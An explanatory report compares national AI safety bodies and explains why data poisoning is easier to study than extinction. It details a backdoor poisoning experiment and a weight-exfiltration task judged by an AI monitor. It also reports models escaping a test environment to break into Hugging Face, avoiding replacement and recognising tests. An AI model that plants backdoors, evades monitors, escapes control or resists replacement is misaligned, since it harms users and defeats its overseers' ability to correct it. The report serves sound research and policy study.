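# Why some national AI safety bodies work on near-term engineering risks such as data poisoning rather than catastrophe or extinction

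## What are national AI safety bodies, and which risks could they work on?

A national AI safety body is a government-backed organisation that studies, tests or sets guidance on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries. They go by names such as institute, centre or office. They all aim to give their government its own technical knowledge of what AI systems can do and how they fail, so that ministers don't have to rely on what AI companies tell them.

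### From Bletchley Park to San Francisco

The British body grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the government announced in April 2023 and gave an initial £100 million. ("Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.) According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the taskforce became a permanent institute that November. The change coincided with an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

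On the summit's first day, the UK government (2023) announced that the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed a declaration. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the signatories warned that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either because people misuse it deliberately or because it departs from what people intend. They also called more everyday concerns, such as bias, privacy and deceptive content, critically important.

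The United States announced its institute in the same week. The U.S. Department of Commerce placed it under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). Its tasks were to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide environments where researchers could test for new risks and deal with known ones.

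Other governments did the same within a year. According to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, Japan and the European Union acted early on, South Korea and Singapore followed at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, and Canada followed that November. Australia, France and Kenya also announced plans. Singapore gave the job to an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre.

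In Seoul, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a network to link these bodies, TIME reported. It first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations" and set four priorities. Three were technical (research, testing, and guidance on how to interpret tests), and the fourth was to include countries at every level of development.

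The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes the network's modest first projects. Governments and charitable foundations committed more than $11 million to research on synthetic content, meaning AI-made text, images and sound, because criminals use it for fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse material. British, American and Singaporean experts also led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. They examined its general academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucinations, which are false statements about material that the model has in front of it. None of this work concerns extinction, but it doesn't show the members' whole agenda. The joint test was a pilot, and its useful finding was that small differences in how teams ran the same test could change the results. The members also agreed on six qualities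 that assessments of AI risk should have, including reproducibility.

### What the bodies do, and what they cannot demand

Much of these bodies' work is evaluation, which means running structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. In November 2024, for example, the British and American institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model for its biological, cyber and software abilities. Digital Watch reports that the testers also tried to get round the model's safeguards, and obtained answers that the safeguards should have blocked. The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, tests leading models before and after release, and reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding.

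Much of the rest of their work is guidance for others on how to test. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the first shared guidance from the international network, which has since dropped "safety institutes" from its name. The guidance covers topics including choosing a benchmark, making results comparable, getting a model's best performance, and keeping proper logs. Members also added their own papers. France's paper recommends that evaluators short of time and computing power first identify the decision the test will inform, then start with a light test. Canada's paper argues for openness about methods, except for details that would help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard.

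Some bodies also contribute to standards, as the American one does through NIST, and some pay for outside research. Britain's institute has over £15 million for grants. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years for work on synthetic content alone.

Nearly all of these bodies lack the power to compel anyone. The UK government stated in 2023 that its institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. The institute's access to unreleased models depends on the companies' goodwill and can be interrupted, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

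The American arrangements are harder to classify. In August 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing frontier models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework is voluntary and that the White House had not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nonetheless calls it a "de facto" licensing system. If Conner is right, companies may be unable to refuse testing in practice, even though the framework is formally voluntary.

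The European Union is the clear exception, because its AI Office, part of the European Commission, both studies AI safety and enforces the law. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Makers of the most advanced models must now address cybersecurity risks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of human control (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*). The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

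### What Britain set out to cover

The UK government gave its AI safety institute three functions in the founding document: to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. It defined AI safety broadly, as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether they affect one person or the whole world. It also named four areas for the first evaluations.

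- Dual-use capabilities are abilities that serve good and bad ends alike. The concern was with criminals and other hostile users who might want help with cybercrime, disinformation, or chemical and biological weapons.
- Societal impacts included biased outputs, loss of privacy, psychological effects, and damage to democracy and to trust in institutions.
- System safety and security meant attacking AI systems on purpose to see whether their safeguards hold.
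- Loss of control covered the possibility that human overseers can no longer constrain what a system does.

Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, wrote in the foreword to the government paper that some risks of AI already harm people, while the existence of others is "more contentious and polarising". She then quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." The sentence comes from Good's 1965 essay about a machine clever enough to design machines better than itself, and about whether people could keep such a machine under control. Two paragraphs later, Donelan promised that the institute would move the discussion away from "the speculative and philosophical" and towards the scientific and empirical.

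These two aims are in tension, and the plan for loss of control was an attempt to satisfy both. The institute's evaluators were to look for particular abilities that would make AI harder to control: deceiving human operators, copying itself without help, and adapting when people try to intervene. Nobody asked the institute to estimate the chance of a machine takeover. The evaluators might also track how far AI can help build more powerful AI, which is a version of Good's scenario that a laboratory can begin to measure.

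The paper comes closest to naming the worst case when it mentions that some experts fear humanity could lose control of advanced systems, "with potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences". It never uses the word "extinction", and it uses "existential" only once, in the foreword, to describe the upsides of AI.

### Four classes of risk

A reader who wants to know what any of these bodies works on needs finer categories than "safety". Four will do for most purposes.

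A near-term engineering risk is a fault in existing AI systems, or an attack on them, that engineers can reproduce, measure and fix. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from so that the model later misbehaves.

Misuse risk is the risk that people will cause harm by using AI as a tool. For example, someone who wants to make a chemical weapon might get useful instructions from a chatbot. The AI does not have to be faulty in any ordinary sense, since it may be doing exactly what the user asked.

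Loss of control means that people can no longer oversee, correct or stop an AI system. In a partial, small-scale example, OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had, on their own, gone outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Escaping a test environment is far less serious than escaping human control permanently, but it is the same kind of failure. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese report on European enforcement, covers the incident and a complaint from Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post.

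Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. For example, AI systems that nobody can switch off could take over the land, energy and materials people need to survive. Catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, that still leaves survivors who can rebuild.

These classes overlap because the first three describe how a harm comes about and the last describes how bad it is. Loss of control could end in extinction or only briefly embarrass a software company. Data poisoning could make a spam filter unreliable, or it could plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present) in software that helps run a power grid.

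How soon a harm could happen is a separate question from how large it would be. A household robot that breaks dishes in the 2040s is a distant risk but a trivial one, whereas a terrorist who used a present-day model to help make a biological weapon would cause a harm both near and catastrophic. Governments regard such catastrophic harms as possible now. When the network launched in November 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce also announced a task force under the American institute to test models in nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber security, with experts from the defence and energy departments and the National Security Agency. A body that concentrates on the near term may therefore still be working on catastrophic risks, depending on which near-term risks it studies.

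Some harms that are already happening are very hard to verify, although people often use "near-term" and "verifiable" as if they meant the same thing. If AI-generated fakes are reducing public trust in news and elections, for example, researchers would have to separate that effect from everything else that lowers trust, and they could not rerun a country's last five years without AI for comparison. The UK government recognised this problem in 2023, when it proposed research into the "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects" of AI on society.

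Some abilities can also be tested now even though they matter mainly because of a disaster that may be years away or never happen. For example, a team can test in a sealed environment whether a model can copy itself to another computer, and a second team can check the result. The test can show whether the model has this ability, but not whether a system would ever use it against its operators or whether they could stop it. Data poisoning is unusual in being both a present risk and easy to check, which may be why people so easily confuse the two properties.

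## Which bodies concentrate on near-term risks, and which do not?

The safety bodies of Japan, Singapore, India and Canada come closest to working only on near-term risks. They mostly write guidance, test everyday AI products and support tools for detecting present-day faults. The American body concentrates on misuse, especially misuse that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Britain, the European Union and South Korea all give their bodies some responsibility for loss of control over AI, and Britain's has done the most experimental work on it. France and Australia are harder to classify, and China has no single equivalent body.

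The premise that national AI safety bodies do not work on catastrophe or extinction is about half right. None of the remits compared below mentions human extinction, but several of the bodies study a catastrophic risk, which is whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

Data poisoning is a smaller part of these bodies' work than its fame might suggest. Japan's body has published a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems, which should cover poisoning, but recent work from the Asian bodies deals more with AI agents that leak data, safeguards that fail in languages other than English, and deepfakes.

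### A rule for sorting them

A reader can repeat the comparison by checking whether each body's own description of its job names misuse or loss of control, then looking for the same two risks in two or three of its publications or projects, from 2025 and 2026 where possible. Misuse includes deepfake fraud as well as weapons. A test of whether an AI system can copy itself or deceive its overseers counts as work on loss of control, even if the test is small and harmless.

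The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* gives two examples of risks that need national attention. One is a model that could help someone make or obtain chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that could evade human oversight, for instance by manipulating people or copying itself without their consent. South Korea therefore scores "remit" for both misuse and loss of control. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* lists testing across languages and cultures, testing of AI agents, and studies of social effects such as emotional dependency. It names neither risk, so Singapore can score only on its work.

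In the table, "remit" means the job description names the risk, and "work" means at least one output deals with it. "Hosted" means the body organised the work but outside experts led the writing. "No sign" means neither the job description nor the listed outputs mention the risk, which does not prove that the body ignores it. A dash marks a missing headcount.

Most of the headcounts are rough figures from the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). Japan's figure of 30 includes part-timers. Britain's figure of 200 presumably includes many people outside the research teams, since the UK AI Security Institute reports over 100 technical staff. South Korea's figure is a minimum, because it counts only the people from the institute who attended one workshop in January 2026.

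| Body | Host | Staff | Stated remit | Typical outputs | Misuse risk | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | About 30 | Study and promote evaluation methods and standards | Red-teaming guide; data-quality guidebook; catalogue of known attacks | Planned | No sign |
| Singapore | Infocomm Media Development Authority; Digital Trust Centre | – | Evaluation and testing, to fill gaps in safety science | Multilingual bias challenge; test of data leaks; Singapore Consensus | Hosted | Hosted |
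| India | IndiaAI Mission | – | Research, draft standards, safety testing | Grants for deepfake detection, a gender-bias benchmark and an attack-testing tool | Work (deepfakes) | No sign |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | – | Research on AI safety risks | Paper on openness in testing; study of AI graders across languages | No sign | Work (funding) |
| France | Several existing state bodies | – | National-security risks, support for regulation, reliability of models | Paper on starting with light tests | Remit, in general terms | No sign |
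| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | – | Monitor and test new AI capabilities and risks | Joint tests with the international network | Unclear | Unclear |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 30 or more | Define and evaluate risks that need national management | Test of data leaks; quarterly forecasts; test prompts on weapons | Remit and work | Remit |
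| United States | National Institute of Standards and Technology | About 60 | Standards and model testing, including for national security | Pre-release model tests; national-security task force | Remit and work | Little sign before 2026 |
| European Union | European Commission | About 60 | Enforce the AI Act; evaluate general-purpose models | Codes of practice; guidelines; evaluation methods | Remit | Remit |
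| Britain | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | About 200 | Give governments a scientific understanding of advanced AI's risks | Over 80 cyber evaluations; self-replication benchmark; tests with criminal requests | Remit and work | Remit and work |
| China | No single host | – | Shared among several institutions | *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from a state standards committee | Work | Work |

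### Guidance, misuse and loss of control

Japan's institute is the clearest case of a body that writes guidance. It has published guides to red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), data quality and incident response. It plans to evaluate the misuse of frontier models, but its annual report doesn't mention loss of control.

Canada's institute is part of the federal industry department and works with the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research organisation, with C$50 million in funding, according to Digital Watch. It worked with Singapore to study whether AI models that grade other models' answers stay consistent across languages. This measurement work would help with almost any class of risk. Canada also helps fund the Alignment Project, a British-led fund launched in 2025 for research into keeping AI systems under human control, but this support isn't apparent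 from the institute's own papers.

France's institute, INESIA, coordinates existing state bodies rather than running a new laboratory. These bodies include the national cybersecurity agency and Inria, the public research institute for computer science. INESIA's remit includes national security, so it probably covers some misuse risk. Australia announced a dedicated institute only in November 2025, so there is not yet much work to classify.

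The American body has put most of its visible effort into misuse. The government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, but it was already working on the risks of weapons and cyberattacks through a national-security task force set up in November 2024. Digital Watch reports that Elizabeth Kelly, its director at the time, said it aimed to reduce present risks while preparing for future ones. Kelly also stressed working with the Department of Energy, which has nuclear safety expertise that a standards agency lacks.

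A misuse test measures how much help a model would give someone with bad intentions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes one. The institute worked with other parts of government to write questions that ask for technical help with crimes, such as how to embezzle money without alerting the auditors. Its researchers reworded the questions many times and put them to a range of models. Another model then graded each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. If many answers are substantial, the model's training to refuse such requests is weak. The institute acknowledges that these tests used only text and single questions. They therefore don't measure how much help a criminal could get by asking follow-up questions.

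Britain's institute chooses its subjects partly by how bad the harm could be. It looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread damage or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes worse, and that a government team is well placed to reduce. The agenda lists six areas:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems
- societal resilience
- human influence, such as manipulation and deception

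Oliver Ilott, then the institute's director, defended this kind of selectiveness in 2024. According to Digital Watch, he argued that no single institution could cover every AI risk, because creating one "would be like duplicating government itself", and that other departments would have to deal with AI risks in their own fields. On this view, a national body should focus on dangers that no other part of government is equipped to study, which in Britain meant those of the most advanced models.

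The team for autonomous systems works on loss of control. Its researchers borrow methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards through everything that would have to go wrong first. They divide each dangerous ability into smaller ones and build a test for each. Their benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for self-replication across the internet has 50 parts. In one task, a model has to smuggle out an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) while doing a legitimate job. It fails if a second AI model, acting as a guard, notices.

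The same team wants to know whether models can do such things and how inclined they are to do them. Its concerns include models that cause catastrophic harm directly or try to "permanently circumvent human control". Britain's institute therefore works on at least one existential risk, although it describes this as a problem of control and oversight.

The European Union has taken up loss of control through law. Makers of the most advanced models must address the risk, and the AI Office has to judge whether they have. According to Digital Watch, the office's main jobs include drafting codes of practice, preparing guidelines and developing ways to evaluate and classify models. This is mostly supervision. Officials need to understand the risk to check a company's plan for keeping a model under control, but they don't have to run a research programme on it.

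### South Korea, Singapore, India and China

South Korea and Singapore did some of their most typical near-term engineering work together. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) tested whether three AI agents would leak sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. AI agents are AI models that can use tools such as email and databases to finish a job in several steps. The researchers gave the agents 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, processing a refund and booking a flight. An agent might leak data by, for example, passing on private details from a departing employee's files to the person taking over.

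None of the agents completed every task both correctly and safely, and they often mishandled data while completing a task. The two institutes built separate versions of the test environment to find out whether the set-up affected the results. Simply counting leaks would make an incompetent agent look safe, because an agent that never manages to send an email can't send it to the wrong person. Baek and colleagues therefore recorded how often an agent failed before it reached the risky step. A company could use the same approach to find a leak in its own product, change the product and test it again.

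South Korea's institute also works on much larger harms. In January 2026 it hosted a four-day exchange with American officials and scientists about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The Korea AI Safety Institute's account of the meeting, *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026), describes research on automatically generating test prompts about such weapons and on testing agents in sealed environments. The institute also publishes quarterly forecasts, for which its analysts study which words recur and connect in news coverage of AI safety. "Regulation" ranked first in its *Release of the Third AI Safety Forecast Report* (2026).

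The Korean institute's risk categories cover loss of control more clearly than its experiments do. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* lists autonomous replication and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as loss-of-control risks. The institute also prepared a map of AI risks in 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank that worked with the Korean institute, linked the map to growing concern about "diminishing human control of autonomous systems" in *Putting Research into Policy Action* (2025).

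The director, Kim Myuhng-joo, nonetheless told the news service MLex in October 2025 that leading institutes were moving from hypothetical threats to malicious use (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). This shift does not necessarily take them away from catastrophic risks.

Singapore's own testing closely fits the focus on near-term risks. In late 2024, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's host agency and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a challenge for more than 350 people from nine countries to test four language models for stereotypes. They worked in English and regional languages, according to the institute. A model that avoids an insult in English may still produce it in another language, and local testers are much more likely to notice.

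Singapore has, however, hosted work on loss of human control over AI. In May 2026 it brought scientists and officials together to agree on research priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors, devotes a section to loss of control and makes it one of seven policy areas. It concludes that current systems aren't capable enough to escape human control altogether, but it cites experiments in which models used more limited abilities of this kind, for instance to avoid being replaced. It also describes a credible fear among scientists that some AI systems could soon behave like an invasive species online.

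Casper and Mindermann include more than machine rebellion in loss of control. People might deliberately release highly independent agents, or AI systems might gradually gain so much economic and political influence that human decisions stop mattering much. Neither would be easy to test with a set of 50 tasks. The group acknowledges that the field still depends more on prediction than on experiment.

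One of their warning signs is a model that can tell when someone is testing it, because it might behave well only during the test. Baek and colleagues noticed agents in their study of office data behaving as though they knew they were in a simulation. An ordinary engineering test can therefore produce evidence about loss of control even when nobody was looking for it.

Staff from the Korean, Japanese and British institutes and the EU's AI Office contributed to the Singapore document as individuals. Their participation shows that people inside mainly practical bodies are taking part in discussions about loss of control, but it isn't good evidence of their employers' priorities.

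The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) give India's institute a broad remit that covers research, draft standards and safety testing. The institute connects universities, start-ups, companies and government bodies through what New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, calls a hub-and-spoke model. Projects under the national IndiaAI Mission, which set up the institute, are practical. The government's Press Information Bureau (2025) announced five of them in October 2025, including a real-time detector for fake voices, a tool that attacks language models to find their weaknesses, and a study of gender bias in AI models for agriculture. Giving a farmer worse advice because she is a woman does real harm, and researchers can check for this bias by changing the gender in a question and comparing the answers.

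The Indian work that least fits the pattern comes from the IT ministry. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that by July 2026, after the United States restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, the ministry was using frontier models to stress-test critical software. It wanted to find weaknesses without waiting for access to Mythos 5. This work defends against serious cyberattacks, a misuse risk, but it reflects the Indian government's priorities more than the institute's.

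China spreads AI safety work across several institutions. Its closest equivalent to the other national bodies is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and state research centres that appeared in early 2025. The Korea AI Safety Institute describes China's wider approach as state-centred and concerned with control and social stability.

China's official documents cover more than near-term risks. In September 2024 its national standards committee for cybersecurity published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* that lists poisoned training data among the risks to deal with, but also warns that future AI systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take control from people. Chinese researchers have also studied such abilities in the laboratory. Casper and Mindermann cite work on self-replication by Pan Xudong of Fudan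 University and colleagues, although a university team's choice of subject is weaker evidence of state policy than the framework is.

### Secret work and missing budgets

Secrecy probably makes misuse work look smaller than it is. The UK AI Security Institute says it can't publish the full scope of its methods and aims, and it leaves almost all of its work on dual-use science out of its public agenda. South Korea's institute also planned to keep its evaluation results confidential, according to Asia Business Daily's early 2025 report *AI Safety Research Director*. The bodies have no similar reason to hide a guide to data quality, which is useful only if companies read it. Anyone who counts publications will therefore tend to overestimate how much of the bodies' effort goes into guidance and everyday faults.

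The public record is also thinner for Canada, France and Australia, which have had less time to publish than Britain. A young body may seem to avoid distant risks when it has not reached them yet. India's classification depends on whether one counts projects funded by the wider IndiaAI Mission. Without them, the institute's record is much shorter, and its row would not include work on deepfakes.

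A body's published remit also doesn't show how much it spends on each risk. Britain's public agenda lists six areas of risk but doesn't give the staff or funding for each. South Korea lists models that evade human oversight as a national concern, but it could have one person or twenty working on the problem. Counting outputs doesn't help, because a leaflet counts as much as a year of laboratory work. An outsider would need each body's spending and staff time by class of risk to measure how much it focuses on near-term risks.

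## Why is data poisoning easier for a government laboratory to study than extinction?

Data poisoning is easier to study than extinction because researchers can poison a model themselves. They decide in advance what the fault will look like, train a model on corrupted data and check whether the fault appears. If they doubt the result, they can repeat the experiment. They cannot run such an experiment on human extinction, so they have to rely on expert judgement and on tests of whether models have abilities that might lead to it.

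This advantage is limited, because researchers can measure a backdoor they planted far more easily than they can show that someone else's model doesn't have one.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, the developer feeds the model a huge collection of text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts each next token, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the right token more likely.

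Developers train language models on far more text than anyone could read. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. Developers therefore collect text from across the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Some datasets are lists of web addresses rather than copies of the pages. If a listed site changes hands, its new owner can replace the text before a developer downloads it.

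Bad data can also enter later, during fine-tuning, when developers train the model on a smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Developers often get these examples from outside contractors, one of whom could be an attacker.

A backdoor forms when a model is trained on enough poisoned documents that pair a trigger, such as a rare phrase, with the behaviour the attacker wants. Ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so they don't pair it with any other behaviour. The model looks normal to testers who don't know the trigger.

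The hidden behaviour can cause minor or serious harm. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors that switch off a model's refusals whenever a user types a certain phrase and poisoned programming assistants that suggest insecure code.

### The experiment with 250 documents

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data. One earlier study assumed the attacker controlled 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more data, so on this view an attacker would have to plant more documents as models grew, and the largest models would be the safest.

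Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight set-ups. They tried each set-up with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and ran every combination three times from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

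The trigger was meant to make a model produce gibberish, which is harmless in a laboratory and easy to score. The researchers gave each model the openings of real documents and let it continue them, with and without the trigger. The continuations without the trigger served as the control. They then compared the perplexity of the two sets. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and for a text of N tokens it is

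perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the i-th token after reading those before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Gibberish scores much higher than ordinary prose. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

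The attack worked on every size of model with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Although 250 was the lowest successful number the team tried, the minimum for this attack is probably between 100 and 250.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the roughly 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model, and 0.00016% of the roughly 260 billion used to train the largest. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the largest model's data, they would have to plant about 155,000 documents of this length. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn from fewer examples, which would offset the greater amount of clean text.

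Experiments that needed less computing power gave similar results. In one set, the team took a public model with 6.9 billion parameters from halfway through its training and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They also checked that it stayed in English after a similar but incorrect phrase. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. However, the attack needed more examples when the researchers packed them closely together. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

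In another set of experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B so that the trigger would make it answer harmful requests. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

The team's division of work also gives some indication of what a government laboratory can afford. Javier Rando, of Anthropic and the university ETH Zurich, designed and ran the 72-model experiment with advice from two Anthropic colleagues. Alexandra Souly, of the British institute, designed and ran most of the cheaper experiments. A laboratory can use public models to study poisoning without paying to build a large model of its own.

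The results don't show that anyone can corrupt a commercial chatbot with 250 web pages. The largest model in the experiment was much smaller than today's leading models. It is also simple to teach a model to produce gibberish, and an attacker might need many more documents to make an AI agent do something harmful only in particular circumstances. Most importantly, the team didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the safety training that companies do before release. Earlier studies disagree about this, and Souly and colleagues say they didn't demonstrate a complete attack.

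The researchers tried to repair the German-switching models by training them further on clean text only. The backdoor gradually weakened, but at different speeds depending on how they had planted it. They had only three cases to compare, so they chose not to draw a general rule.

### Where NIST places poisoning

Vassilev and colleagues wrote their guide for NIST, the American standards agency, to give engineers a common vocabulary for attacks on AI. Its authors included staff of both the American and British institutes, and one author, Xander Davies, also worked on the 250-document study. Japan's catalogue of known attacks is similar.

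The guide classifies an attack by five things:

- the type of AI system, which is either predictive (such as a spam filter) or generative (such as a chatbot)
- the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens
- what the attacker wants to achieve
- what the attacker can control
- how much the attacker knows about the system

For generative AI, the guide treats data poisoning as a supply-chain attack, one that exploits the developer's dependence on material from other people. The attacker needs control over some of the training data but not access to the finished model. In a "prompt injection" attack, the attacker instead puts instructions into text that the finished model reads.

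Attackers can use backdoors for several goals. A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is an attack on availability, because people cannot use the model properly. One that makes a model suggest insecure code is an attack on integrity, because the model seems to work but its output helps the attacker. One that removes refusals enables misuse.

These categories help engineers design defences. A dataset's publisher can issue a digital fingerprint of each page so that developers can detect later changes. Developers can also try to filter out poisoned text, though Vassilev and colleagues warn that it may be very hard to find in a large collection. If prevention fails, engineers can limit the damage by treating the model as an untrusted part of a larger system, for example by requiring a separate check before it can move money.

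The guide classifies attacks by five criteria, and severity of harm is not one of them, so a backdoor in a recipe app and one in a hospital's software could get the same label. The guide also leaves out faults that occur without an attacker, and it does not recommend how much risk is acceptable. Engineers can agree on the guide's vocabulary even if they disagree about whether AI threatens humanity.

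### Why extinction resists the same treatment

The poisoning experiment was informative because the researchers had defined failure in advance and had a control for comparison. They could also repeat each trial and try out a repair. All of this is hard to do when studying extinction.

The easiest part of studying extinction is defining it, although many surveys combine it with permanent "disempowerment", which is much vaguer. Researchers can't have a control group, because there is only one humanity. A trial would be unethical and impossible to repeat. Researchers can test safeguards against smaller failures, but they can't check whether those safeguards would prevent extinction.

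We can learn very little about the risk of extinction from the fact that AI hasn't yet caused it. If the risk were the same every year and each year were independent, ten years without an extinction would rule out only an annual risk above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even that is too generous, because AI changes so quickly that last year's risk may be a poor guide to next year's, and because nobody would be left to do the calculation if extinction had occurred.

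Engineers estimate the risk of some disasters that have never happened. For a nuclear power station, they can measure how often pumps and valves fail, then combine these rates to estimate the chance of a particular accident. But nobody has reliable rates to put into the British institute's fault trees for loss of control, such as how often an AI system able to escape would try to, or how often its operators would notice in time. Researchers can use the trees to decide what to test, but they can't yet use them to reliably estimate the probability of losing control.

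### How far the forecasts differ

Without experiments, people ask experts to estimate the chance of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, made an early large attempt in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It included specialists in particular risks and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, with prizes for good ones, but their estimates hardly moved closer together.

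In 2023, a larger survey asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers. For the 2026 study, the audience at a Harvard University event on the subject answered nearly the same question, and their median was about 50% before the event began. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried about the risk than most, and the study also used different wording and a different answer format.

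Two more recent sets of forecasts concern catastrophe rather than extinction. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts, in its survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, about an AI-related disaster that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard, introduced in September 2026, on which four leading AI models make forecasts about a similar outcome.

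| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 40–60% |
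| Expert panel, 2026 | AI-caused deaths of over 10% of people | 2100 | 5% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | AI-caused deaths of at least 10% of people | 2100 | 12.3% |

The last two rows are estimates of the chance of a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity, not of extinction. A disaster that killed a tenth would leave more than seven billion people alive, so the chance of extinction must be lower.

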